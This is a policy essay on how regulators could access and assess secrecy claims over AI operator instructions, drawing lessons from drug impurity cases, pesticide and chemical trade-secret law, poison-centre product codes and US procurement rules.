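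EMA used experiments on rats to estimate the cancer risk from NDMA. A daily dose of 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gave half the rats tumours. EMA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so one 50,000th of that amount would cause one extra cancer per 100,000 people. For someone who weighs 50 kilograms, this is 96 nanograms a day for 70 years, or about 2,450 micrograms in total. Spread over six years, the same total is 1.12 micrograms a day.

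The highest average that any drug maker reported for its tablets was 24.1 micrograms of NDMA in a full daily dose of valsartan, 21.5 times the amount estimated to cause one extra cancer per 100,000 patients over six years. EMA therefore estimated 21.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients who took that dose for the same period. Some batches also contained a related carcinogen, NDEA, which raised the worst-case estimate to 29.5 per 100,000, or about one in 3,400.

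The FDA estimated one extra cancer among 8,000 patients who took the highest dose for four years. That is close to EMA's figure for NDMA after adjusting for the shorter period. Both risks are small compared with a European's roughly one-in-two lifetime chance of getting cancer. EMA's method was deliberately cautious. A Danish study of 5,150 patients found no clear increase in cancer, but it followed them for only 4.6 years on average, which is too short to measure a lifetime risk.

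### Why nobody found it sooner

Routine tests missed NDMA mainly because they weren't designed to detect such small amounts. The reporting threshold for impurities in valsartan was 0.05 percent, or 500 parts per million, and even the worst batch contained less than half that. Huahai had noticed an unidentified signal where NDMA would appear on its test charts, but dismissed it as noise.

Inspections didn't find the problem either. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) describes FDA reports from November 2016 and May 2017 that cited defects at the company, including poor cleaning and disinfecting. Andre argued that inspectors can't assess the chemistry of a process, so regulators must assess it from the manufacturer's filings. He said that the use of sodium nitrite "should have been a red flag" and that regulators could have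 predicted the NDMA, because food chemists already knew that nitrites and amines could form such compounds.

If Andre is right, reviewers had enough information but didn't ask how the chemicals would react with each other. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since even outsiders could find some of that information. In *Sartan Case Study*, Teasdale (2019) told an EMA meeting that the exact process change was not public at first, but that a Huahai patent showed the use of sodium nitrite.

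Some of the contamination came from outside the process that suppliers describe in their files. Suppliers often recover used solvents, which can carry NDMA into a process that wouldn't otherwise produce it. EMA acknowledged that authorities don't generally assess this risk because solvent recovery isn't part of the declared process. An operator's filing could have a similar gap if it covered Mira's template but left out the memory notes and web pages that the software adds later.

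Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond normal industry practice. The FDA replied that normal practice doesn't always meet its manufacturing rules. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that the agency's leadership had earlier taken a more forgiving view. The company and its regulators probably share the blame.

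### What European regulators recommended

European regulators said in a June 2020 report that they hadn't previously recognised nitrosamines, the family that includes NDMA, as possible impurities in valsartan and similar drugs (EMA, *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*). They called for clearer responsibilities among the companies that make a drug and better guidance on impurities and manufacturing.

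The recommendation most relevant to AI would require ingredient makers to collect information on how they developed a process and report it during inspections, according to Citeline's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson*. There was good reason to require this, because inspectors had found problems at some plants after the impurities were discovered. Spinei (2019), in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, listed these problems, including poor knowledge of how the process was developed, ineffective control of changes and incomplete documents. EMA had drug-quality specialists accompany the inspectors on three of the inspections.

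EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) reported that regulators had dealt with most of the recommendations by April 2025. Companies that apply to sell a drug in the EU must now also assess the risk of nitrosamines.

For operator instructions, a comparable rule would require a short note with each important change, explaining why the operator made it and what they tested. The note should also explain how the change interacts with the other layers. For example, a memory feature is ordinary, and Mira's instruction to bring up "something you have been waiting to tell them" is mildly manipulative, but together they could lead Mira to mention a user's dead mother just as the user tries to leave. A regulator who read the two files separately could easily miss this.

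### An ingredient on file by its trade name

The valsartan reviewers could read a description of the process, but in a US pesticide case, the agency's file identified two ingredients only by brand name.

Besides test data like Monsanto's, a company that wants to sell a pesticide must send the EPA a confidential statement of formula. According to Judge Robertson's opinion in *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Browner* (1996), the company must list each ingredient's chemical name, trade name, supplier, amount, purpose and CAS number, a standard chemical identifier. The product label names the active ingredients, which kill the pest or weed, but usually leaves out the "inert" ones, which may help the product mix or stop it from caking. Inert ingredients aren't necessarily harmless. At the time, manufacturers used more than 2,000 of them, and the EPA hadn't tested most of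 them for toxicity.

In 1991 two public interest groups requested the formula statements for six products, including the weedkiller Roundup. The EPA withheld the identity of every inert ingredient except water in one product. In October 1996 Judge Robertson ordered the agency to release most of the common names and CAS numbers, because neither the EPA nor the industry had shown that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A similar request might fail today, because the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Argus Leader*.

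Robertson couldn't order the release of two ingredients in another weedkiller, Weedone LV4. The form identified them only by trade name, so he concluded that there was "nothing to disclose". The groups said they had worked out that one was a surfactant, a detergent-like substance, similar to a known chemical. An official who relied on the form alone would have known less about this ingredient than the groups did. The EPA may have known more from the supplier or another file, but Robertson did not address that.

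An operator could create the same gap by writing "vendor's default filter" on a regulator's form. A reader wouldn't know which messages the filter blocks or what users see when it does. Because "default" means whatever the vendor currently uses, the entry would stay accurate even if the vendor replaced the whole filter. Vagueness could also protect an operator from public records requests, since an agency can't release information it doesn't have, as it did for the maker of Weedone LV4.

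The regulator could prevent this with fairly little effort by rejecting any entry for an outside component that lacks the supplier's name, the exact version and the number of a file describing it. The FDA already asks for similar detail in letters of authorization. If the vendor hadn't filed anything, the regulator would find out when the operator submitted the form and could ask the vendor directly. Whether the vendor could justify keeping the details from the public would be a separate question.

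### Which changes need permission

Drug regulators sort changes by how much they could affect a product. In the United States, a company must get the FDA's approval before it sells a drug made with a major change. It usually gives the FDA 30 days' notice of a moderate change and can proceed if the agency doesn't object, though it can make some moderate changes as soon as it gives notice. It reports minor changes once a year. The EU similarly requires approval for major changes, a waiting period for many smaller ones and a later report for the most minor. Under EMA's guideline, a supplier must tell every customer and authority before it changes its master file, and each customer must then report the change for its own drugs.

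These systems depend heavily on companies to classify their own changes. Huahai told the FDA that its change was minor, and Redica, which writes about drug inspections, wondered whether the agency had ever followed up. An AI operator could make the same mistake in good faith, because a small edit can have a large effect. xAI blamed three lines for Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

Requiring approval for every change wouldn't work for text that changes weekly, because the operator would write four more versions during a 30-day wait. The wait would also delay urgent repairs. When Grok started praising Hitler, xAI needed to change its instructions within hours. In similarly urgent cases, US drug rules let a company add a safety warning to a label before the FDA approves it. Annual reports would also be too slow, since a harmful prompt may be in use for less than a day.

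Sorting changes by subject would be more practical. A regulator could require a few days' notice before an operator changed instructions on cancellation, payments, self-harm or users under 18, with an exception for urgent repairs. For everything else, the operator's server could send the regulator a copy as soon as a new version went live. The regulator could leave most copies unread until it received a complaint, much as the FDA does with master files until an application refers to them. The regulator would still need a separate check that the copies matched the text in use. Advance approval might be worth the delay for a few products, such as companion apps for children.

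Drug makers can also avoid some filings by getting approval for a range of conditions, called a "design space". If they have shown that a process works across a range of temperatures, for example, moving within that range doesn't count as a change. An operator could similarly file a template with a list of permitted names, personalities and subscription plans, which would cover all 48 versions of Mira's instructions. This would be riskier for free-form wording, because a model's response to one sentence is hard to predict from its responses to two others, whereas a chemist who has tested a reaction at 60 and 80 degrees can often predict what will happen at 70.

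If a developer with 5,000 operators updated its filter, a rule copied from Europe's master files would require 5,000 reports of the same change. The developer could instead file once and list the affected operators, as the FDA asks suppliers to do when they amend a master file. Operators would still need advance warning so they could test their instructions with the new filter.

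## Checking whether a secrecy claim is justified

A regulator can read a file without deciding whether its contents deserve secrecy, but it has to decide once it wants to publish part of the file or someone files a records request. By then it may hold thousands of pages that companies marked "confidential" out of habit. Mira's maker would lose nothing by marking every line of its prompt as secret, including the greeting. Under the US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), officials rarely tested such claims for the first 40 years. In 2016 Congress required them to.

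### About 14 challenges a year

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must first send the EPA a premanufacture notice, which describes the chemical and includes any safety data the company has. Before 2016, a company could usually just mark what it wanted kept secret, and the EPA treated it as confidential unless the agency chose to challenge the claim.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reported that the share of these notices in which companies claimed the chemical's identity as secret had reached 92 percent by 1990. In a 2005 audit for Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that about 95 percent of notices contained some information that companies called confidential.

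The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. The agency mainly chose claims that looked both doubtful and important, such as those covering health and safety studies, so the rest may have been sounder. An EPA study in 1992 had found extensive problems, but the agency told GAO that it lacked the resources to find out how many claims were inappropriate. In a 2010 audit, EPA's inspector general wrote that the agency's procedures were "predisposed to protect industry information". GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reported that it was still unknown how many claims were justified.

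The EPA drew up two remedies in the early 1990s but adopted neither. One would have required senior company officials to certify that their claims met the legal requirements, and the other would have required companies to reassert their claims later. Industry representatives told GAO they had no objection in principle to reasserting claims after a considerable time, such as five years or more. Congress included both ideas in the 2016 amendments and set the term at ten years.

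### From claim to decision

When a company files a secrecy claim, it must now state that it has protected the information, that competitors couldn't readily work it out from the product, and that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. TSCA thus keeps the harm requirement that the Supreme Court dropped from FOIA in *Argus Leader*. The company must also substantiate most claims by answering the EPA's written questions, such as whether the information already appears in a patent and whether a competitor could identify the chemical by analysing something that leaves the factory.

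That last question also works well for prompts. A regulator could ask Mira's maker whether a user can get the app to output its instructions and what the company did to find out. A company official would have to sign a specific answer, which OpenEvidence did not give Pathway.

The EPA must then decide within 90 days on every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on a representative sample of at least 25 percent of the other claims open to review, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

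Many secrecy claims aren't open to review. Companies don't have to justify them, and they never expire. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* lists the exempt categories, which include manufacturing processes, sales information, supplier and customer names, the full composition of mixtures, production volumes and specific uses of a chemical. Lawmakers who copied this list for AI could easily exempt everything that matters. Mira's prompt, for example, is arguably both the process for making the character and the full composition of the product.

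If the EPA denies a claim, it must explain why in writing and wait at least 30 days before releasing the information, which gives the company time to sue. If it approves a claim to keep a chemical's identity secret, the public gets a generic name and a unique identifier instead. The company proposes the generic name, which under the U.S. Code must describe the chemical's structure "as specifically as practicable" while protecting the confidential features. For example, "substituted phenol" reveals the basic ring of atoms but not what is attached to it. The unique identifier is a code that the EPA assigns to the chemical and uses in its public records, so readers can tell that a safety study and a later restriction concern the same chemical without learning what it is.

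The EPA was late in assigning the identifiers. Denison, a scientist at EDF, complained that it had only recently begun to do so, and that it presented its first decisions three and a half years after the law required them.

A code for operator instructions would be easy to provide and probably more useful than one for chemicals. A regulator could announce that version 212 of Mira's instructions, in use from 3 to 9 March, discouraged users from cancelling. A user who had tried to cancel that week would know that the finding applied to her, and the company's wording would stay secret. The generic name would need more supervision, because a company left to choose it would probably obscure the passage's purpose with a name like "subscriber engagement guidance".

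### What the EPA had decided by April 2025

The EPA's statistics cover cases it received between 22 June 2016 and 1 April 2025. Most filings about several chemicals count as several cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all cases | Share of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 26% | 61% |
| Denied in full | 3,042 | 12% | 28% |
| Approved in part, denied in part | 1,168 | 5% | 11% |
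| Exempt from review | 4,006 | 16% | – |
| No decision required, for other reasons | 2,235 | 9% | – |
| Withdrawn by the company | 573 | 2% | – |
| Remainder | 7,520 | 30% | – |
| Total | 25,027 | 100% | 10,693 decisions |

The remainder was calculated by subtraction because the EPA's figure for pending cases can't be right. Adding its 17,364 pending cases to the 17,507 completed ones gives 34,871, almost 10,000 more than the EPA received. The pending and completed figures are close, so someone may have entered an old count of completed cases in the row for pending ones.

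The EPA rejected at least part of the company's secrecy claim in 39 percent of final decisions, a high rate given that companies had to certify their claims and usually explain them. This suggests that the EPA protected a good deal of information without cause in the decades when it challenged 14 claims a year. A rejected claim wasn't necessarily dishonest, since a company with a real secret can also lose by answering the questions badly.

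The checks also led to some disclosure. EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory* records that the agency moved 377 chemicals from the secret part of its national list to the public part in 2021, 579 in 2023 and 1,109 in 2024. Some chemicals lost their protection through reviews of secrecy claims, and others through an exercise in which companies reported which chemicals were still in use.

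Speed was a bigger problem. If cases arrived evenly, only about 700 of the 7,520 unresolved ones could have been less than 90 days old. Some of the others may not have been late, because the EPA had until February 2026 to finish a separate review of older chemicals, and the total probably includes cases from that review. Computer problems added to the delays. In 2024 the agency sent out final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals.

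### The first claims to expire

The first claims under the 2016 rules reached their ten-year limit on 22 June 2026. The EPA must warn companies 60 days before a claim expires. A company that wants to extend its claim must apply at least 30 days before it expires and explain why the information still needs protection. The agency should decide by the expiry date and can grant up to ten more years.

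The EPA has to review every extension request, not just a 25 percent sample. But its slides for companies, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), show a weakness in the test. Except for chemical identities, a company can ask the agency to rely on the reasons it gave with its original filing. The form then has no space to update them, so the EPA could be relying on reasons from 2016, which can't show whether a competitor has since published the same information.

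If a company doesn't apply in time, its claim lapses and the EPA may publish the information without another warning. But if the EPA is late with its notice or review, the information stays secret until the agency catches up. This difference is reasonable because publication can't be undone, but an understaffed agency could extend claims for years by doing nothing.

EPA (2026) announced its first list of expiring claims on 24 April, 59 days before the earliest ones expired. This was one day short of the required notice, although the agency may have written to some companies sooner. The list covered claims due to expire by 31 July, and the agency planned to update it monthly. Steptoe (2026) expected several thousand submissions to come up for expiry by the end of 2027 and reported that officials were "scrambling" to prepare the online system. In late May the EPA was still removing entries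 that weren't subject to expiry and had not yet published expiry dates for all the secret chemicals on its list.

The EPA has apparently not published any results since June, so it's unclear how many companies applied for extensions or how many it granted. The most informative number would be how many claims lapsed because nobody asked to renew them. The owners no longer valued those secrets, and the agency could release them without a dispute.

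### Fracking chemicals on FracFocus

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Many drilling companies list the chemicals on FracFocus, a public website. If they mark an ingredient as confidential, they report its concentration but not its name or identification number.

*An Environmental FOIA*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that at least 70 percent of disclosures in 2015 withheld one or more ingredients. The figure doesn't show how much was missing, because a form with one of 30 chemicals withheld counts the same as a form with 20 withheld. Only a small minority of states required companies to support secrecy claims with facts, and most neither verified the claims nor gave people a way to challenge them.

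In 2016 FracFocus began letting companies list additives and ingredients separately, so that readers could see every chemical without seeing how the company combined them. Companies had said that competitors could work out their recipes from the earlier forms, which showed which ingredients went into which commercial additive. If companies had mainly wanted to protect recipes, they should have withheld much less after the change. But researchers at the University of Chicago found in 2020 that withholding rates remained high. Some chemical names may have been valuable on their own, but it seems at least as likely that companies kept claiming secrecy because doing so had no downside for them.

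A register of operator instructions could use the same technique by listing the subjects a prompt covers separately from its wording. Experience with FracFocus suggests this wouldn't reduce excessive secrecy claims unless somebody also checked them.

### Redactions in California's and New York's AI laws

The main state laws on advanced AI are closer to FracFocus than to TSCA. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

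SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted framework to the state, and it has no procedure for an official, a researcher or a member of the public to contest a redaction. The attorney general enforces the law, and could probably demand the full text in an investigation and argue in court that a redaction wasn't necessary. But the attorney general would first need a reason for suspicion, and the best one might be in the redacted passage. The developer does file some material in confidence, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but that isn't a check on what it removed from the public framework.

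The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact trade secrets from the published text but gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a fuller version on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's SB 53, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee it. The amended act still lets developers redact trade secrets. If it also keeps the right of access on request, New York's officials can routinely read what the public can't, but if it omits that right, as California's law does, they will have to rely on their general powers of investigation.

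Neither law covers the maker of an app like Mira or requires anyone to publish operator instructions. A law on operator instructions modeled on these two would let Mira's maker publish the greeting and replace the rest with "removed: trade secret, methods of retaining subscribers". A regulator could at least see from that label where to look, so the company would have a strong incentive to make the next one vaguer.

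### Two proposed fixes

Hattingh criticised the bills behind these laws in September 2025, before either governor had signed, and proposed two changes. One would bar a developer from citing trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact that information for other reasons, such as public safety.

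The other proposed change was a procedure for testing redactions. The developer would send its redactions to the attorney general with its reasons. The attorney general would assess them and, before rejecting one, let the developer respond and suggest another way to inform the public. The developer would then publish a corrected version. Hattingh pointed out that such challenges are fairly common elsewhere, and that federal law on hazardous chemicals lets even members of the public petition for one. California adopted neither change.

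A developer might object that "reasonably informed" is too vague to follow. Hattingh accepted that people would disagree about it, but thought that nobody could list all the important safety information in advance. A list seems more practical for operator instructions, because a legislature can name the subjects that affect users most, such as cancellation and self-harm.

Hattingh also expected developers to complain about the burden. He replied that they would make the first judgement themselves and remain largely free to choose what to put in the framework and how to phrase it. That freedom is a weakness in his proposal, because a developer that can't redact an embarrassing detail may not write it down. The problem is smaller for prompts, because an operator writes them to control the product. Mira's maker can't make the cancellation instruction vaguer without changing what Mira does.

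Finally, an attorney general's office may lack the staff and expertise to judge secrecy claims. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have had outside auditors look at redactions, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer, with much else to examine, would do it well. A small team of officials could handle claims from a few large developers with one framework each, but not from thousands of operators.

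### A ten-year secret in a one-week prompt

If a regulator treated every version of an operator's prompt as a separate secret, both the review and a ten-year term of protection would be pointless. The EPA made about 1,200 final decisions a year, and two dozen operators that changed their prompts every week would produce about that many versions. A decision that took the full 90 days would arrive about 12 versions late, and a ten-year term would protect each version for more than 500 times as long as the operator used it.

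A new version usually keeps most of the old text, though. Some lines in Mira's instructions might last for years, so publishing the March version could reveal most of the September one. It would make more sense to attach the claim to a passage rather than to a version. Similarly, under TSCA, the first approved claim for a chemical identity sets a single expiry date for the substance, and later filings don't extend it, even if they come from another company. Software could compare successive prompts and give each passage the date the operator first claimed it. A reworded passage should keep its old date unless the operator explains what is new, so that operators can't extend a claim by changing a few words.

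The term could then be much shorter, perhaps a year for a passage in use and three months after the operator drops it. These numbers are guesses, because there is little evidence on how long a prompt's wording keeps its commercial value. Some operators would have good reasons to ask for more time, since a retired passage might describe a feature the company plans to bring back or help users get around a safety rule that still applies. But most would probably not bother to renew a secrecy claim for a greeting or a list of permitted emojis, so the regulator would have to judge only the passages that operators cared enough about to defend.

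## Giving different readers different amounts

If Mira's maker wins its secrecy claim, the public can't read the instructions, but a state investigator or a doctor treating a user in crisis might still need to see some of them. Tiered access gives different classes of reader different amounts of the same confidential material. Chemical regulators in the United States and Europe both use it, partly because doctors can treat a poisoning better when they know which chemical caused it.

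### Who may read a chemical secret

Before 2016, TSCA largely limited access to federal employees and contractors, according to Denison (2018), in *EDF comments fault EPA for deviating from the law*. Congress then added three classes of reader:

| Reader | What they must show | Agreement | When the company hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments | They need the data to administer or enforce a particular law | Signed with the EPA before access | At least 15 days before |
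| Health and environmental professionals, outside emergencies | A written statement of need | Signed before access | At least 15 days before |
| Doctors, nurses, poison-centre staff, officials and first responders, in an emergency | Reasonable grounds to suspect an emergency or an exposure, or to think the data would help with treatment | Signed afterwards, if the company asks | After the reader has the data |

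Governments face the most paperwork. Under the EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018), a state must cite the law it is enforcing and explain how it will protect the data. The EPA looks for trained staff, a list of authorized readers, locked storage and a record of every copy. It also checks whether the state's laws let officials withhold business secrets from public-records requests, give companies a chance to object and appeal, and punish employees who leak. Without these protections, a journalist could get from the state what the EPA had refused to release. States with very open records laws may struggle to qualify. A state can get its safeguards approved in advance, then send only a short request when it needs information.

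In an emergency, a doctor can phone EPA, including at night and on weekends. Under EPA's guide for emergencies, callers should give their name, position and employer, describe what has happened and confirm that they will use the information only for that emergency. The agency can give the answer over the phone. The doctor may share it with the patient, or with whoever makes medical decisions for the patient, but anyone who willfully reveals it to an unauthorized person risks a fine and up to a year in prison. The company can demand a written explanation and a signed agreement later, once the delay can no longer harm the patient.

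Another federal law lets the doctor go directly to the company instead of the agency. In a medical emergency, a company must immediately tell a treating doctor or nurse the identity of a chemical, even if it is a trade secret. The company can ask for a confidentiality agreement, but can't make the doctor sign one before disclosing the identity.

The EPA expected few people to use the new access rules. Its *Expanded Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information* estimated six requests a year: two from governments, three from professionals outside emergencies and one from an emergency responder. The agency expected each government request to take about 21 hours of work. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) kept the estimate of six. These are forecasts rather than counts of actual requests. One reason for the low forecasts may be that doctors have to know which chemical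 to ask about, and poisoned patients usually bring in a bottle rather than the name of a chemical.

### A code on the bottle

Poison centres in the EU receive more than 600,000 calls a year, and about half of the incidents involve children. In more than 40 percent of cases the product is hard to identify, according to a newsletter from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that Chemycal reposted. A name like "Ultra Power" doesn't help much if several cleaners have similar names or the manufacturer has changed the recipe.

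EU law therefore requires companies to file the composition of mixtures that are hazardous to health or physically dangerous, such as flammable ones, with a national body. In Germany, that body is the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). The company also prints a 16-character code, called a unique formula identifier, on the label.

The company makes the code by entering its VAT number and a number it has chosen for the formula into ECHA's online generator. It then files the code with the formula. A parent whose child has swallowed some cleaner calls the poison centre and reads out the code and the product's name, as the Maltese regulator MCCAA (2026) explains. The centre looks up the formula and advises the parent or doctor on treatment. The parent doesn't need to see the formula, and a competitor who reads the label can't work out the ingredients from the code.

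A manufacturer can give one composition several codes, but it can't use the same code for different compositions. Suppose a factory sells the same cleaner to two supermarket chains under different names. If both bottles had the same code, anyone could tell that the contents were identical. The factory can avoid this by giving each brand its own code and filing the same formula under both. If it changes the ingredients, it generally needs a new code.

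### Missing and mistaken filings

Inspectors in 18 European countries checked 1,597 products in the first half of 2025. ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026) gives the results:

| Requirement | Products to which it applied | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The company had filed the product | 1,432 | 19% |
| The code was on the label | 1,203 | 15% |
| The filing agreed with the safety data sheet | 1,272 | 17% |
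| The filing agreed with the label | 1,272 | 13% |

These shares don't describe the whole European market, because each country chose which products to check, and some looked for risky ones. The figure for missing codes probably also overstates companies' carelessness. Inspectors began the project believing that shops could still sell some old stock without a code, but ECHA changed its interpretation of the law in June 2025.

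The most worrying errors were differences between the filing and the safety data sheet, a document that describes a product's ingredients and hazards. Of the 221 products with such differences, 63 percent had a mismatch in the ingredients, or about one in nine of all the filings inspectors compared. In some cases the error may have been in the data sheet, but in others a doctor with the correct code could have received the wrong list of ingredients. ECHA suggested that companies might be keeping the two documents in separate systems and updating them at different times. xAI had a similar problem when it updated its public copy of Grok's prompt by hand.

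One weakness of tiered access is that the person best able to recognise a hazard may not be allowed to see the information that would reveal it. Poison centres hold the formulas companies file, but they don't normally inspect shops and factories. Inspectors do, but EU law limits the use of the filings to emergency health care and statistics. ECHA wrote that inspectors therefore appear to have no right to see them. National bodies disagree about what they can share and often decide case by case. Inspectors were in contact with those bodies or with poison centres for only 43 percent of the products they checked.

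Inspectors found 155 products whose code also appeared in another filing, which is allowed only if the compositions are identical. The compositions differed in two cases, and in another 31 the inspectors couldn't tell. ECHA noted that this could happen when another company had made the other filing and the inspector couldn't see it. If the formulas differed, a poison centre could advise a parent about the wrong product. The case is good evidence that inspectors couldn't see all the information they needed, but ECHA didn't report any patient harmed in this way. The inspectors' report recommended that the European Commission give them more direct access to the filings, or at least let them see the report that a company receives after it files.

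### A code for each conversation

An operator could attach a similar code to every conversation. A Mira user who complained that the app wouldn't let her leave could copy the code from a menu and send it to a consumer regulator. An authorized official would enter the code and retrieve the exact model configuration behind the conversation. The official could then see which of the 48 versions of the instructions had been used, even if the operator had changed them since.

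To make this work, the operator's server would save a short record with every reply, listing the versions of the template, filters, tool descriptions and model, the sampling settings, and the result of any routing decision. A conversation's code would have to lead to a series of records, because consecutive messages can go to different models and the operator can change its instructions halfway through a chat.

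The records needn't take up much space. The server could store each version of a text once and save only a reference to it with each reply. Ten 32-byte references take 320 bytes per reply, so an app that sends a million replies a day would add about 117 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Retrieved web pages and memory notes would need more room because they differ between conversations and can disappear, so the server would have to keep copies.

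The record could identify the developer's filters and added text by a version number, which the regulator would look up in the developer's own confidential file.

The European rule about codes would also be useful here. Each code should lead to only one set of records, but two users with identical instructions should get different codes. If codes were random, competitors couldn't compare them to learn which users were in the same experiment or how often the operator rewrote its prompt.

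Unlike the formula for bleach, a complete record of Mira's input could include private information about the user, such as her name and notes about her divorce. The system should therefore show most readers the template with its blanks empty. An official could see the filled version if the user agreed or a court ordered it. If she sent the code herself, the form could ask for her consent at the same time.

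Different readers would also need different parts of the configuration. A psychiatrist might want a plain summary of how Mira handles goodbyes and talk of suicide, while a state attorney general would want the exact wording and its history. Doctors have a weaker case for access here than they do with poisons, because they may need to know a chemical to choose the right treatment but can usually treat a suicidal patient without reading a chatbot's instructions. The codes would probably be most useful to investigators.

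TSCA's 15-day warning would need changing for AI operators. It is fairly harmless for chemicals because the EPA already has the file when it notifies the company. An operator that held its own records could use the 15 days to alter them, and one that rewrote its prompt every week could replace the relevant version twice. The regulator should secure a copy of the records before telling the operator that a state wants to read them.

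Operators should be able to avoid missing codes and filings more easily than chemical companies can. Their software could hold each reply until it had saved a record. It could also build the record from the text it was about to send to the model, so employees wouldn't have to keep two copies consistent. This would prevent most honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator could still program its server to save false records.

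### What US agencies can ask AI vendors for

The US government already has two levels of access to information about AI models, but as a customer rather than a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told them how to check in the office's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

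At the minimum level, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. The vendor can provide all of these without revealing a prompt.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, for example because the public will use the chatbot. This enhanced level covers "system-level prompts", the types of answer that filters block, and the results of tests for bias. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what the vendor has added to change the model's answers, including system prompts, filters and further training. The memo is unusually relevant to operators, since many AI rules apply only to developers. If Mira's maker sold a version to a federal health agency, the agency could ask for the operator's text as well as the developer's.

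But Vought let agencies decide whether they need the enhanced level, and told them to focus their requests on truthfulness and neutrality, which probably wouldn't cover an instruction to make cancelling difficult. He also warned that what an agency can learn when it buys through a reseller depends on whether the developer cooperates. The memo doesn't apply when an agency examines a product as a regulator or law enforcer, so a consumer regulator couldn't use it to investigate Mira. This is another form of the inspectors' problem in Europe, because the officials who might read a prompt would be checking it for political bias, while those who know most about manipulative sales practices would need a different power to see it.

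It is unclear whether any agency has obtained a prompt this way. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, but the memo doesn't require them to report which documents they request or receive. It also has no instructions on who within an agency may read a prompt or how to store it, so vendors would have to rely on general secrecy laws and their contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

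The General Services Administration (GSA) has been writing its own contract terms for AI. Industry objected strongly to the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring noted that the revised June draft exempted trade secrets from the vendor's duty to provide documentation.

That exemption seems too broad for prompts, because a vendor could withhold its operator instructions just by calling them a trade secret. It would be better to require the vendor to give the agency the text and require the agency to keep it confidential.

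The clause is in force but isn't yet a permanent regulation. GSA issued it on 1 October 2026 as a "deviation", which lets the agency use new contract terms before it completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms took effect on 19 October and include some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

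If the final terms keep the June exemption, an agency that wants to read a prompt will need to ask for it separately, under M-26-04 or in its own contract. The agency would still have some leverage, because it can buy from another vendor. A regulator doesn't have that leverage over Mira's maker, which can sell to the public without selling to the government.

### Opening files to outside researchers

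Officials may have the right to read a file but lack the time or expertise to understand it. Christopher Morten, an American law professor, argued in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that agencies should share more of what they hold with outsiders under controlled conditions. He objected to treating every confidential document as something an agency must either publish to everyone or keep to itself.

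Morten argues that a company mainly loses money when a competitor uses its trade secret, but a university researcher can study the secret without competing. An agency could therefore choose readers who have a public-interest purpose, make them sign agreements, restrict what they do with the material and punish those who break the rules. Researchers could publish their conclusions without publishing the secret. TSCA already gives doctors similar access, and Morten would extend it to people such as researchers and journalists, who can find problems that officials have missed.

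A takings claim would also be weaker after controlled disclosure than after full publication. In *Monsanto*, the company complained partly that competitors would benefit from its data. If ten researchers read Mira's prompt and none gave it to a competitor, the prompt would keep most of its commercial value. The agency would still need legal authority to share the file, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to disclosures to researchers as well as to the public.

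Companies could reasonably object that AI researchers often move between universities and AI developers. Someone who had studied one company's instructions might be writing similar ones for a competitor six months later, perhaps without meaning to copy them. An agency could exclude people with current commercial ties and bar readers from working on competing products for a year, though the one-year bar might deter some of the most knowledgeable people. Each additional reader would also increase the risk of a leak.

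Researchers would object that if they can't quote the line telling Mira to hide the cancellation steps, readers have to take their word for it. An agency should keep the exact version of the file the researchers studied and let a second team apply to see it and check the finding. A conversation code or version number would let both teams refer to the same text in public.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a version of this idea to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that these companies don't publish. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or to children, or the measures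 companies take against those risks. They must make their results public free of charge.

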